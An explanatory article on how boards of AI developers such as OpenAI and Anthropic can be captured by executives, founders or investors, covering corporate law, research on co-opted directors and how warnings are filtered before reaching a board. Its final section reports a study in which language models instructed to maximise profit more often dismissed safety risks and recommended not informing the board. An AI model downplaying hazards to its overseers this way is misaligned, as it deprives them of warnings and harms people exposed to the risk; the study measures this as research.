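# Capture of governing boards at AI developers and its effect on safety decisions

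## What these boards decide and what capture means

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company. At an AI developer, a company that trains large AI models, that authority can extend to safety decisions, which are decisions to train, use internally, release, restrict, pause or withdraw a system, or to change the company's rules for doing so. A board is captured when its decisions consistently serve the party it oversees, or another interested party, at the expense of the board's purpose. Economists and political scientists developed the idea for government regulators, and it also applies, with some changes, to boards overseeing a company's executives.

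Two of the leading AI developers have given their boards unusual weight. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both departed from the normal corporate form. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) traces that choice to a theory that developers who seek only profit will make unsafe choices when those are more profitable. Anthropic's seven directors now oversee a company worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of its shares, which began trading on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

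### Powers and duties

Delaware's law matters most because a majority of large American companies incorporate there. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, also lists Delaware as its state of incorporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the certificate of incorporation (the founding charter) gives some of that power to somebody else. In practice, directors meet a few times a year and let executives run the company. They still choose the chief executive, approve long-term strategy, and oversee how management handles risk and obeys the law. They can also delegate most of their authority to a committee, even one with a single member. A safety committee could therefore hold stop power, the authority to halt a training run or a release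 without anyone else's consent.

Directors owe the company a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and to read critically what management gives them. Courts enforce the duty of care only when directors have been grossly negligent. The State of Delaware's plain-language guide, *The Delaware Way*, calls the business judgment rule the centrepiece of this law. Under that rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if most directors had no conflict of interest and acted carefully and in good faith. Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. A board that approved a dangerous release on the chief executive's advice would therefore have a good defence in court, so a court ruling will seldom settle whether the board was captured.

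Delaware law has no general rule requiring a board to approve the release of an AI model. The decisions most likely to reach the board are changes to the company's safety framework (the written policy that matches dangerous capabilities with safeguards), the release of a model that the company's own tests place in a high-risk tier, a pause that would cost a lot of revenue, and the dismissal of a chief executive over safety. Staff and executives usually decide the rest, including which tests to run, how to read an ambiguous result, how strictly a model should refuse requests, and when employees may start using it for their own research. Some financial decisions also belong on the board's list, although they would not normally be classed as safety decisions. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, almost entirely for computing and infrastructure, come to roughly $895.4 billion, according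 to The Tech Portal, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within a year. Commitments of that size make it harder for a company to pause.

### To whom the directors answer

In an ordinary for-profit corporation, such as Google's parent Alphabet or Microsoft, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that when safety and profit conflict, Delaware's norm is to put shareholder returns first, although the business judgment rule gives safety-minded managers considerable leeway. The norm constrains directors most when somebody offers to buy the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Gadinis said that even directors who thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum would have breached their duties by refusing a price so far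 above their advisers' valuation.

Whether a decision suggests capture depends on the board's purpose. Directors of an ordinary corporation who choose revenue over a modest gain in safety may be doing exactly what they were elected to do. Outsiders can call that choice reckless, but it does not show that investors have captured the board. The same vote at a company with a public mission could be a symptom of capture.

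OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. But directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries as such, so a member of the public endangered by a model has no claim under this provision. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. (At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough.) Directors who are informed and disinterested satisfy the duty if at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve their decision.

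The first Delaware ruling on these duties came on 29 July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues describe the case in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. An independent committee at a private company agreed to a financing that would raise two existing investors' holdings from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. The court held that the directors' purpose differs from that of an ordinary board, even in a sale of control, but dismissed the claims under the lenient standard just described. So the public benefit corporation form permits directors to put safety ahead of profit but does little to compel them to. McDonnell and Rozenshtein go further, arguing that a company can treat the public benefit as a pretext and that neither the duties nor the disclosure rules would do much to stop it.

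A nonprofit parent is a stronger safeguard. A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect or sue its directors, it cannot distribute profits, and its directors must pursue its mission. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a business beneath it to raise capital. That business is now a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation above it. The weakness of nonprofit boards is that they usually choose their own successors, and few people can hold directors accountable if they drift from the mission through self-dealing, incompetence or misreading it.

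Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a single special share that elects four of the company's seven directors. Delaware allows a charter to give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and in general only the holders of that class can then remove them without cause. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. It has to work through the directors it elects, who owe the same three-way duty as their colleagues. The trust and the OpenAI Foundation are both mission guardians, bodies that hold power over a company to protect its stated purpose rather than investors' returns. A mission guardian can itself be captured, so using one moves the problem of capture up a level.

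### A test for capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues of industry influence on American AI policy, defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. In the classic account, published by the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms use regulation to keep competitors out. Later work added the opposite case, in which firms obtain rules that are too weak. Influence alone is not capture under the study's definition. Regulators need the industry's expertise, and directors need that of their executives at least as much.

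The first condition is hard to apply to boards, because a reckless release may by luck do no harm for years, or ever, and a careful one may end in disaster. It makes more sense to judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it, and to ask whether the body would have decided otherwise on the same evidence if it had not depended on the interested party. If so, the decision shows signs of capture. A body is captured if it repeatedly makes such decisions and they sacrifice the purpose it was given.

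Dependence here includes more than financial ties. Delaware's statute on conflicted transactions usefully defines a "material relationship" as a familial, financial, professional, employment or other tie that one would reasonably expect to impair a director's objectivity. Under the same statute, nomination or election by an interested person is not, by itself, evidence that a director has a conflict. That seems right, because somebody has to appoint every director and the test is whether the tie changed the vote.

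The test is hard to apply to cultural capture, one of the mechanisms that Wei and colleagues list, in which officials come to share the industry's assumptions through common backgrounds, friendships or admiration. A director who has absorbed the chief executive's outlook votes sincerely, and board minutes won't show whether she would think differently if she had kept different company.

### One release, five explanations

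Suppose a developer has built a model that writes software. Its safety team reports that the model broke out of its restricted environment in 3 of 20 trials. The product team replies that the trials used a setup no customer will have. The chief executive recommends release, and the board approves it by five votes to two.

In the captured version, three of the five directors who vote for release owe their seats to the chief executive and hope he will reappoint them. He has promised investors a launch this quarter. The three find the safety team's report convincing and tell one another so, but they vote for release. If three people without those ties held their seats and read the same papers, the release would fail by five votes to two.

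In a second version of this case, the five board members have no such ties. They read both documents, question both teams and bring in an outside evaluator, who thinks the product team's objection is half right. They conclude that the model's benefits justify the remaining risk. Another careful board might have refused, but the difference would be honest disagreement, not a result of this board's dependence. The decision may still be a terrible mistake.

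A small change makes this a case of incompetence. The five directors are independent and have the whole report, but none of them understands what such a trial measures, and they take 17 clean runs out of 20 for a good result. Other independent directors who knew as little would have voted the same way, so replacing the five would help only if the new directors knew more.

In another case, the board never receives the report, only a one-page summary describing "minor findings", and approves a proposal it would have refused had it read the original. Directors without ties would also have approved it on the basis of that summary. Because the test holds the evidence fixed, it classifies the vote as ignorance rather than capture. But if the directors knew a full report existed and did not ask for it because the chief executive would have resented the request, the test should be applied to their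 earlier decision not to ask, and the finding changes to capture. Management deceives a board if it misleads it even once, but a board has made itself dependent on management if it could commission its own advice and chooses not to year after year.

In the last version, the charter reserves release decisions to the founder, as Delaware law allows, and the board's approval is a formality. The founder could release the model even if all seven directors refused, so the board lacks legal power. The distinction between lacking power and being captured is less clear when a founder has enough votes to remove directors at will. A director who approves a release to keep her seat is dependent on the founder, while one who refuses and is replaced only lacks power.

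### Who might capture a board

Executives are best placed to capture a board, because they work with it constantly and prepare most of what it reads. Founders often hold shareholder votes as well as executive posts. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that seven co-founders of Anthropic together control 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose.

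Investors in young companies tend to ask for board seats. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms, which buy stakes in start-ups, take seats to reduce their risk, and that as a group they often hold most of the board's votes. Through the board they can influence who runs the company, what it spends and whether it is sold. Commercial partners may be both investors in a company and suppliers to it. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all sell chips or computing services, invested $26 billion in Anthropic alongside its public offering. Their stakes show only that they have an opportunity to influence the company.

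Employees with equity gain when the share price rises, and they can press a board by threatening to leave together, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. They can also have formal power. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing to mean that founders and employees acting together could overrule the trust. Governments can press a board as customers or regulators, but they may not favor caution. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that states in an AI arms race may have little wish to restrain the technology's destructive uses.

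Capture is hardest to recognise when the group responsible is a faction committed to one view of the mission. Its members may have no interest in money. They may believe that almost any release is too dangerous, or that almost any delay will lead to deaths, and choose new directors who agree. Strong convictions don't disqualify a director, since mission-driven boards recruit people for them. The problem arises when directors vote with the faction against their own reading of the evidence because they owe it their seats or standing.

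### How much one decision proves

A board's flawed-approval rate is the share of seriously defective proposals that it approves. Independent boards also approve some defective proposals, so an unsafe decision cannot prove capture. In an invented example, the rate is 80% for captured boards and 40% for independent ones, and an observer initially thinks a particular board is 30% likely to be captured. If the board approves a defective proposal, the probability of capture rises to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 46%. If it refuses, the probability falls to 12.5%, so capture remains possible. Five approvals of defective proposals in a row would raise the probability from 30% to about 93%, provided that each vote counts as separate evidence. Real observers have less information, since they seldom learn which proposals were defective or which ones management withdrew before a vote.

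A captured board can also make a safe decision. The chief executive may want a delay, perhaps because the product is unreliable or a larger launch is coming, and directors who approve whatever he asks will approve the delay. Independent directors would have delayed too, so this vote passes the test even though the board is captured. In other cases, the captor wants the delay. A partner with a competing model might press a dependent board to hold back a release that the evidence supported, and to the public this would look like caution about safety.

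## How appointment, pay and personal ties make directors dependent

A director's dependence on management often begins with her selection as a candidate. Shareholders of a listed company elect the directors but seldom choose between rivals. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) notes that the chief executive at the very least approves the list of nominees, and that shareholders almost always elect everyone on it. When a seat falls vacant between annual meetings, the sitting board usually fills it (Hasan and Miah, 2025, *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*). Since 2003, the main American stock exchanges have required nominating committees made up entirely of independent directors, so the chief executive cannot sit on the committee, but he can still suggest names.

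The power to remove a director matters as much as the power to appoint one. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director without warning or a formal meeting, so each director depended on her colleagues to keep her seat. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) describes a model by the economist Vincent Warther in which each director privately learns something about the chief executive. A director who voices bad news may lose her seat if she is in the minority, so several directors can share a doubt and all stay silent.

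Fees give a director another reason to stay on good terms with management, especially if she would struggle to replace the income. By contrast, Adams and colleagues report that boards tend to be more independent where outside directors own more stock, which makes sense because shareholders lose money when a chief executive wastes company funds. But stock also gives a director a reason to want a profitable launch. At a company with a public mission, it can therefore reduce her dependence on management while tying her to investors' interests.

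Friendship and shared background are harder to regulate. Economists call outside directors "gray" if they have known social or professional ties to the chief executive, and studies often count them separately from independent directors. A chief executive who favours like-minded candidates may simply want colleagues he can work with.

### Why a successful chief executive gets a weaker board

In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) offer an explanation of why directors who take their job seriously would knowingly accept a friendlier board.

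In their model, a chief executive runs the company for one period, and the directors use the results to revise their estimate of his ability. They can replace him from a pool of candidates, or keep him and bargain with him over his salary and the board's membership. The board then decides whether to get another signal of the current chief executive's ability. The signal is costly, and more independent directors are more willing to get it. After seeing any new signal, the board again keeps or replaces the chief executive, and the company earns a second-period profit that depends on the ability of whoever holds the job.

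The chief executive values his job beyond its salary. Any extra signal directors get by monitoring him can only increase his risk of losing it, so he wants directors who are less inclined to monitor. His bargaining power depends on how able he seems compared with possible successors. He has none after a bad first period, but after a good one the directors would be worse off letting him go, so he can ask for higher pay, a friendlier board or both.

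In equilibrium, a successful chief executive wins larger concessions on board independence than on pay. Directors regard their present degree of independence as about right, so they lose little by giving up a small amount of it. If they give up an amount δ, their loss is roughly ½cδ², where c measures how quickly the losses grow, while a raise of s dollars costs the full s. Halving δ therefore cuts the loss to a quarter, but halving the raise only halves its cost. The slightly less independent board then regards its own make-up as about right, so another good year for the chief executive can reduce its independence again. Long-serving chief executives are also mostly those who performed well, since boards replaced many of the others. For both reasons, board independence falls with the chief executive's tenure.

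In this model, the company accepts weaker oversight to keep a chief executive it would struggle to replace, without anyone being corrupt or deceived. *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (2017) notes that talented chief executives may therefore have boards that are less independent. Good results under a compliant board are poor evidence that compliance helped, since the chief executive's talent may explain both. Adams and colleagues also describe models in which a strong board does harm because a chief executive who expects the directors to use the threat of dismissal against him puts less effort into the company.

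The bargain looks worse when safety is at stake, because a chief executive gains leverage from the company's performance, while weaker scrutiny may harm people outside the company. A founder whom most of the staff would follow to another employer has even more leverage than the model accounts for, because the company could lose its staff as well if it dismissed him.

Historical data support the model only in part. Using records from 1920 to 2011, *CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2020) found that board independence rose when a new chief executive took over and fell as the chief executive's tenure lengthened, more steeply after strong performance. But tenure had only a small effect, much smaller than boards' tendency to stay as they were. When companies hired a chief executive from outside, independence fell first and rose later, which the model does not predict. Share prices also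 rose when powerful chief executives died in office, which suggests that investors thought they were entrenched.

### Independent on paper

Most of this research treats directors as independent if they have no job at the company and no known ties to it. Coles and colleagues instead measured co-option, the share of a board's directors appointed after the current chief executive took office. They applied this measure to American companies in the S&P 500, MidCap and SmallCap indexes from 1996 to 2010, a sample of about 18,200 company-years.

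On average, 69% of directors were formally independent and 47% were co-opted, meaning they had joined the board under the current chief executive. The two shares were almost uncorrelated. About half of the independent directors had joined under the chief executive they were supposed to oversee. As a chief executive's tenure lengthened, his appointees replaced the directors who had preceded him, while the independent share of the board stayed near 69%. A company could therefore report the same level of independence every year even as the directors who had hired him left.

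Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so the study counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced. This crude rule gave a forced departure rate of 2.5% a year. On boards with average co-option, poor share returns made a forced departure considerably more likely. That link was nearly two-thirds weaker on boards with co-option one standard deviation above average, where about 79% of directors were co-opted, and it almost vanished on fully co-opted boards. The result does not show that co-opted boards force out fewer chief executives overall. When returns matched the market's, co-option was associated with more departures, perhaps because it tends to peak at the end of a chief executive's tenure.

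The same increase of one standard deviation was associated with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year. The executive's wealth did not become more sensitive to the share price, so the higher pay was not compensation for extra risk. Capital spending was higher by 3% of its average, but this result disappeared when the researchers controlled for industry instead of each company's fixed characteristics. They could not tell whether the extra spending harmed shareholders.

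Directors' formal independence explained little of the variation in chief executives' dismissals or pay. Coles and colleagues found that monitoring was weaker on boards where more of the independent directors had joined after the chief executive, and stronger where more had joined before. This may explain the mixed results of earlier studies of board independence.

An unusually powerful chief executive might obtain both a friendly board and a large salary without the first causing the second. To reduce that problem, the researchers compared each company with itself over time and checked that neither the chief executive's tenure nor the directors' inexperience explained the pattern. They also used a rule, proposed for the stock exchanges in 2002, requiring independent directors to hold a majority of seats. Companies that fell short mostly added directors. These directors all joined under the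 sitting chief executive, so the rule raised co-option for reasons unrelated to the chief executive's performance. Because the reforms also affected companies in other ways, the researchers subtracted the change at companies that already complied from the change at those that did not.

The pay effect remained clear in this test, but the dismissal effect was significant only at the 10% level, and the investment effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The new pay estimate was almost four times the original, which is a reason to trust its direction more than its size.

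### From pay to safety

Several later studies connect co-option with harm to people other than shareholders. Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues (2021), in *Fiduciary duty or loyalty?*, compared co-option with penalties imposed on American public companies from 2001 to 2015. A one-standard-deviation increase in co-option was associated with 4.3% more misconduct, or about $323,000 more in fines, and the link was strongest for environmental and workplace violations. Co-opted directors attended fewer meetings, proposed fewer agenda items and were paid more than was normal in their industry. The link with misconduct was stronger where directors had close social ties to the chief executive or worried more about their own careers.

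Zaman and colleagues also used the sudden deaths of chief executives as a source of unplanned change and got consistent results. However, penalties cover only the violations that regulators catch. The effect was also stronger where the chief executive had less power, which is hard to explain if chief executives simply dominate their boards. Okafor and co-authors (2022) studied American companies from 1996 to 2017 and found that boards with more co-opted directors showed less commitment to employee welfare. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, report that such boards also adopt more defences against takeovers, which protects executives from outside discipline too.

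The exchanges' rule change also produced evidence for formal independence. Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024) compared companies that had to move to a majority-independent board with those that already had one. Injuries at the affected companies fell by 9%, and their likelihood of violating federal workplace safety standards fell by 17%, according to Legal Dive. Many of the new directors must have been co-opted under the other study's definition. The two findings are compatible if an independent director appointed by the chief executive watches him less closely than one who was there before him, but more closely than a subordinate would. The reforms also required fully independent audit, pay and nominating committees, which may account for part of the improvement.

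A chief executive's job security can also have good effects. *The bright side of co-opted boards* links co-opted independent directors to more innovation, since a chief executive who does not fear dismissal can accept the risk of failed projects. *Board co-option and corporate environmental orientation* makes a similar argument about reducing waste. Hasan and Miah reviewed 30 articles on co-option and found both harmful and beneficial effects. Co-option makes the chief executive's judgement more likely to prevail, so its effect on safety depends on what the chief executive wants.

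### OpenAI's board by this measure

Sam Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, after several years on its nonprofit board. In the table, co-opted directors are those who joined the board after he became chief executive.

| Director | Joined | 16 November 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive | 2015 | Not co-opted | Not co-opted |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Before 2019 | Not co-opted | Left |
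| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist | Before 2019 | Not co-opted | Left |
| Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora | 2018 | Not co-opted | Not co-opted |
| Tasha McCauley, entrepreneur | 2018 | Not co-opted | Left |
| Helen Toner, policy researcher | 2021 | Co-opted | Left |
| Bret Taylor, former co-chief executive of Salesforce | November 2023 | | Co-opted |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | | Co-opted |
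| Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony | March 2024 | | Co-opted |
| Paul Nakasone, retired general | June 2024 | | Co-opted |
| Zico Kolter, computer scientist | August 2024 | | Co-opted |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi, infrastructure investor | January 2025 | | Co-opted |
| Paul Christiano, AI alignment researcher | September 2026 | | Co-opted |
| Co-option | | 1/6 = 17% | 7/9 = 78% |

The last column counts the directors who remained after the economist Lawrence Summers resigned in November 2025, plus Christiano. Any other appointment since then would raise the figure slightly. The column treats Altman as a continuing member, although he was off the board from November 2023 to March 2024. If the count started from his reinstatement on 22 November 2023, under a deal that also brought in Taylor, six of the nine directors would be co-opted, or 67%.

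Just before Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's co-option, the share of directors appointed after the chief executive took office, was far below the 47% average in the American sample. Almost all the directors who knew OpenAI before Altman ran it have now left, and co-option is about one standard deviation above that average. Coles and colleagues found that at this level, poor returns put a chief executive's job at much less risk. Their sample consisted of listed companies judged on share returns, so their numbers cannot be used to predict how a nonprofit's board would respond to a safety failure.

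The measure is a poor guide to individual directors. Toner, the only co-opted director in 2023, voted to dismiss Altman. Brockman counts as not co-opted, but he worked for Altman and resigned in his support. Coles and colleagues also use a second measure, the share of the board made up of independent directors who preceded the chief executive, which avoids the error about Brockman by excluding employees. That share was two of six (33%) on the 2023 board, almost exactly the sample's average, and is one of nine (11%) on the present board.

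A director's appointment date is also weak evidence of who chose them. Taylor and Summers joined through a compromise with the board that had dismissed Altman, and according to press reports, investors had put Taylor on a list of possible directors. At a company still run by a founder, nearly every outside director joined after the chief executive. At Anthropic, that includes any directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected.

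Christiano's appointment has the same weakness. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano announced that he would serve on the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety work. He wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also called his colleagues' attitude to these issues encouraging and asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they could verify.

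Measures of co-option count Christiano's appointment the same as that of an old friend of the chief executive. But Christiano has made his position public, so quietly approving a release he considered reckless would damage his reputation. That is a reason to expect him to be independent, though his votes will be better evidence. A critic whom the other directors regularly outvote can also make a board look more independent than it is.

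### Outside interests

Co-option also doesn't account for directors' financial interests. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe app sells access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. Taylor co-founded Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, a market in which OpenAI could be both supplier and rival. OpenAI has described both men as independent directors. Neither man's business makes him dependent on Altman in any obvious way, but each business could gain or lose from what OpenAI releases and on what terms. These interests would not necessarily favour faster releases, since a competing product might benefit from a delay.

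Investors' interests are usually easier to see. When the venture capital firm Spark Capital led a funding round for Anthropic in 2023, its partner Yasmin Razavi joined the board because of the firm's stake.

The most contested case is Altman's. He told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI. A year later, Toner alleged that he had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. His legal ownership was a matter of record, but OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name temporarily and that he had no financial interest in it. OpenAI transferred control of the fund to someone else in 2024. If that account is right, Altman had little to gain from favouring the fund. Toner's complaint about disclosure would still stand, because directors cannot manage a conflict of interest they don't know about.

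## How control of information shapes what a board can decide

Even an independent board can approve a dangerous release if a warning never reaches it, or reaches it in a form that doesn't seem alarming. Each person who passes the warning up to the board can weaken it without lying.

### From the engineer to the vote

In the earlier example, the model broke out of its restricted environment in 3 of 20 trials. The engineer who runs the trials decides what counts as a breakout. If she suspects that a fault in the setup caused one of the three, she may record only two. Her manager can ask her to repeat the trials before anyone writes them up, which may be good science but takes two of the three weeks left before launch.

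The result then goes to internal review, often by a panel of research, product and legal staff. The product team argues that no customer will have this setup, and the panel may lower the risk rating or approve the release on condition that somebody adds monitoring later. An executive can keep the result from reaching the panel by saying that the rules don't require a review for this version.

Someone on the executive's staff writes the summary for directors. A test result of "3 of 20" may become "rare, under artificial conditions", and the summary may include the panel's approval but leave out its disagreements. Lawyers may cut more, since a written warning can become evidence in a lawsuit. The chief executive and the chair then set the agenda. They can put the item in an appendix, give it ten minutes after the budget, or hold it until the next quarterly meeting, when the model will already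 have customers. At the meeting, the chief executive usually presents the item, and the engineer isn't there to correct any errors.

Small losses add up as a warning moves up to the board. In a hypothetical example, four people must each pass on an engineer's warning, and each independently does so at full strength 80% of the time. The board then gets the full warning only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If the engineer can also write to the directors directly, and half of such messages get through, the board gets the full warning about 70% of the time. The improvement is smaller if both routes tend to fail together, for instance because the engineer fears for her job.

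A board needs someone to filter test results, because developers run far more tests than part-time directors could read about, and most results don't matter. But the people who choose what to pass on are often the ones whose plans a warning would disrupt.

### Why a strict board may learn less

The chief executive has the most control over what directors hear, and how much he tells them may depend on how strict they are. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) starts from the premise that a board both advises and monitors the chief executive, and relies on him for information in both roles.

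In the model, a company must choose one project from a great many. The chief executive knows which group of projects deserves a closer look. The directors sometimes know this too, but when they don't, they can't judge any project until he tells them. He prefers a different project from the one that is best for shareholders, and he also values being in charge. Once the directors know where to look, they work out which project is best and decide how hard to try to take over the choice. If they fail, they advise him.

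A chief executive who shares what he knows with the board gets better advice, but the directors become more likely to overrule him because informed directors gain more by taking control. In the model, an uninformed board takes control with probability *Ig*², where *I* is the board's independence on a scale from 0 to 1 and *g* is the gap between the project he prefers and the one shareholders would want. An informed board takes control with probability *I*(σ² + *g*²), where σ² is the uncertainty he would still face after hearing the board's advice. Sharing information therefore raises his risk of losing control by *I*σ², which is larger when the board is more independent.

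As a simplified example, suppose a chief executive values control at 10 and the board's advice at 3. If speaking openly to a moderately independent board raises his risk of being overruled by 20 percentage points, his expected loss of control is 2, less than the advice is worth, so he speaks. If a fully independent board raises the risk by 40 points, the expected loss is 4, so he says nothing. Shareholders may then be better off with the moderately independent board, since the fully independent one lacks the facts to advise him or to overrule him wisely.

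But whether the theory recommends a friendly board depends on how much the chief executive values control. If he cares little about it, he will share information even with a fully independent board, so shareholders should have one. If he values control so highly that only a very weak board could win his confidence, a fully independent board can again be best, even though he tells it nothing, as long as the directors have a fair chance of learning the facts without him. Between these extremes, shareholders do better with a friendly board.

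Splitting the board's two jobs removes the dilemma. Some European countries have a supervisory board separate from the one that manages the company, and Adams and Ferreira suggest that a committee of an ordinary board, such as the audit committee, can do some of the supervisory board's work.

### When the chief executive can ask an AI instead

*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025; working paper revised August 2026) adds a private AI adviser to a related problem. In the model, a chief executive finds a possible deal and has an even chance of assessing it correctly herself. If she can't, she can ask the board, which usually gets it right, but asking reveals that she failed. A chief executive who has failed once has a one-in-three chance of solving a new problem, compared with one in two for a replacement, so a board willing to act will dismiss her.

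The owners choose how likely the board is to be tough in this sense, a probability the paper calls π. She will ask for help only if

π ≤ (1 − η)*w* / *B*

where 1 − η is the chance that the board solves the problem, *w* is her bonus for success and *B* is the value she places on keeping her job. Now suppose an AI can solve a fraction κ of the problems that defeat her, and nobody will know she used it. Keeping quiet costs her less than before, and the limit on π falls to (1 − η − κ)*w* / *B*. The owners respond with a friendlier board. Because her job is safer they can also pay her a smaller bonus, which gives her even less reason to seek the board's advice and pushes them to make the board friendlier still.

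In the paper's illustrative case, the board solves 60% of the hard problems and the AI 20%. The best probability of a tough board falls from 50% to about 28%. The company is worth less because it keeps weak chief executives longer, and the chief executive is no better off because lower pay cancels out her greater security. She still takes her problem to the board in the end, so the damage comes from the AI being available, whether or not she uses it.

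The company can still gain if the AI makes the chief executive better at assessing deals, although the board becomes friendlier in that case too. Giving directors their own AI can make the board stricter only if it improves their advice much more than AI helps the chief executive. If both benefit equally, the board still becomes friendlier.

These results depend on some strong assumptions. The AI must be a worse adviser than the board, since otherwise the CEO would have no reason to consult the directors. Owners must be free to choose the board, but a cap on severance pay must stop them from simply compensating her for the risk of dismissal. Ferreira and Li do not test their predictions on data.

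### What follows for calls for maximum independence

Both theories give a reason to doubt that making every director stricter will always improve oversight. But they describe business opportunities and judge a board by what shareholders gain. A chief executive with a promising deal wants good advice on it, while one with a failed safety test may want only to launch on time. The directors could then get him to disclose the result only by promising not to stop the launch, which would make the disclosure of little use.

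The better remedy is to make the board less dependent on the chief executive for warnings of problems. In Adams and Ferreira's model, strict boards become more attractive as directors become more likely to learn the facts themselves. In Ferreira and Li's model, however, directors who can discover a problem on their own are no better off, because they treat the chief executive the same way whether she confesses or they find out. Ferreira and Li add that penalties for hiding information would help if the board could prove the concealment, but they assume that contracts cannot describe unforeseen deals.

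Directors can depend less on the chief executive's candour for safety information than for other information. A company can specify in advance which test results must go to directors and by what date, and it can treat a missing report as misconduct. Such a rule would let a developer have a strict board without relying on the chief executive to volunteer information about the dangers listed in advance. Directors would still need the chief executive or staff to speak up about any others.

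### Profit as a filter

People and software lower in the company also decide what is worth a director's time. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether an instruction to pursue profit changes that decision when a language model makes it. The models acted as an assistant reporting to the finance chief and board of a fictional cleaning-products maker with $85 million in yearly revenue. Each read one document and returned its findings, a severity rating and a recommendation on whether to tell the board.

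The documents described real but uncertain dangers, each with a reassuring comment from an in-house expert. In one, workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters. Another showed that near-misses were several times more common on the night shift, which the safety manager attributed to good reporting. The third concerned a bathroom cleaning product whose eye irritation score was on the border between two hazard classes.

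The study tested eight models: o4-mini, Grok-3-Mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B, ERNIE-4.5 and Seed-1.6. Each model handled every document 50 times under each of three sets of instructions, for 3,600 trials in all. A panel of three models judged whether each answer had dismissed the risk. One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also among the eight tested. In a check, the panel's judgments agreed reasonably well with those of two human reviewers.

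| Instruction added | Recommended telling the board | Answers dismissing the risk, compared with no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | |
| Maximise profit; avoid both needless escalation and missed risks | 60.5% | +6.8 points |
| The same, with the costs of both errors stated | 66.0% | +5.4 points |

The first profit instruction reduced the number of warnings sent to the board by about a fifth. The models recognized the danger, mentioning it in more than 99% of their written reasoning. But they more often used profit as a reason to dismiss the risk, and less often as a reason to investigate it before it became expensive. They also rated the same facts as less severe. In a follow-up with four models, an instruction to put safety first changed the rate of dismissive answers by only 0.6 percentage points.

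The models varied widely around the average. The rate of dismissive answers rose by 20.7 points for o4-mini but hardly changed for Claude, Gemini or Qwen. In a small further test, letting o4-mini reason for longer reduced its shift to about 3 points. All eight models are small or dated by the standards of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence of how a current model would behave.

So's paper deliberately uses borderline cases. A preference for profit can tip the decision when a competent reviewer could go either way. When the danger was clear, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model told the board about it regardless of its instructions, according to the paper, which gives no figures for those cases. The profit instruction also had little effect in the bathroom cleaner case, because most answers accepted the expert's view even without it. Many disputes over AI models are borderline,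 including the one over the three breakouts.

The drop in reports to the board may overstate the effect of profit alone, because both instructions also warned the models against escalating routine matters. In So's follow-up, which removed that warning, a bare profit goal still made dismissive answers 8.3 points more common, but the published results do not include how often the models recommended telling the board. The injury report also stated that the company's threshold for informing the board was five incidents in a quarter, and there had been four, so not telling the board was arguably consistent with the company's rules.

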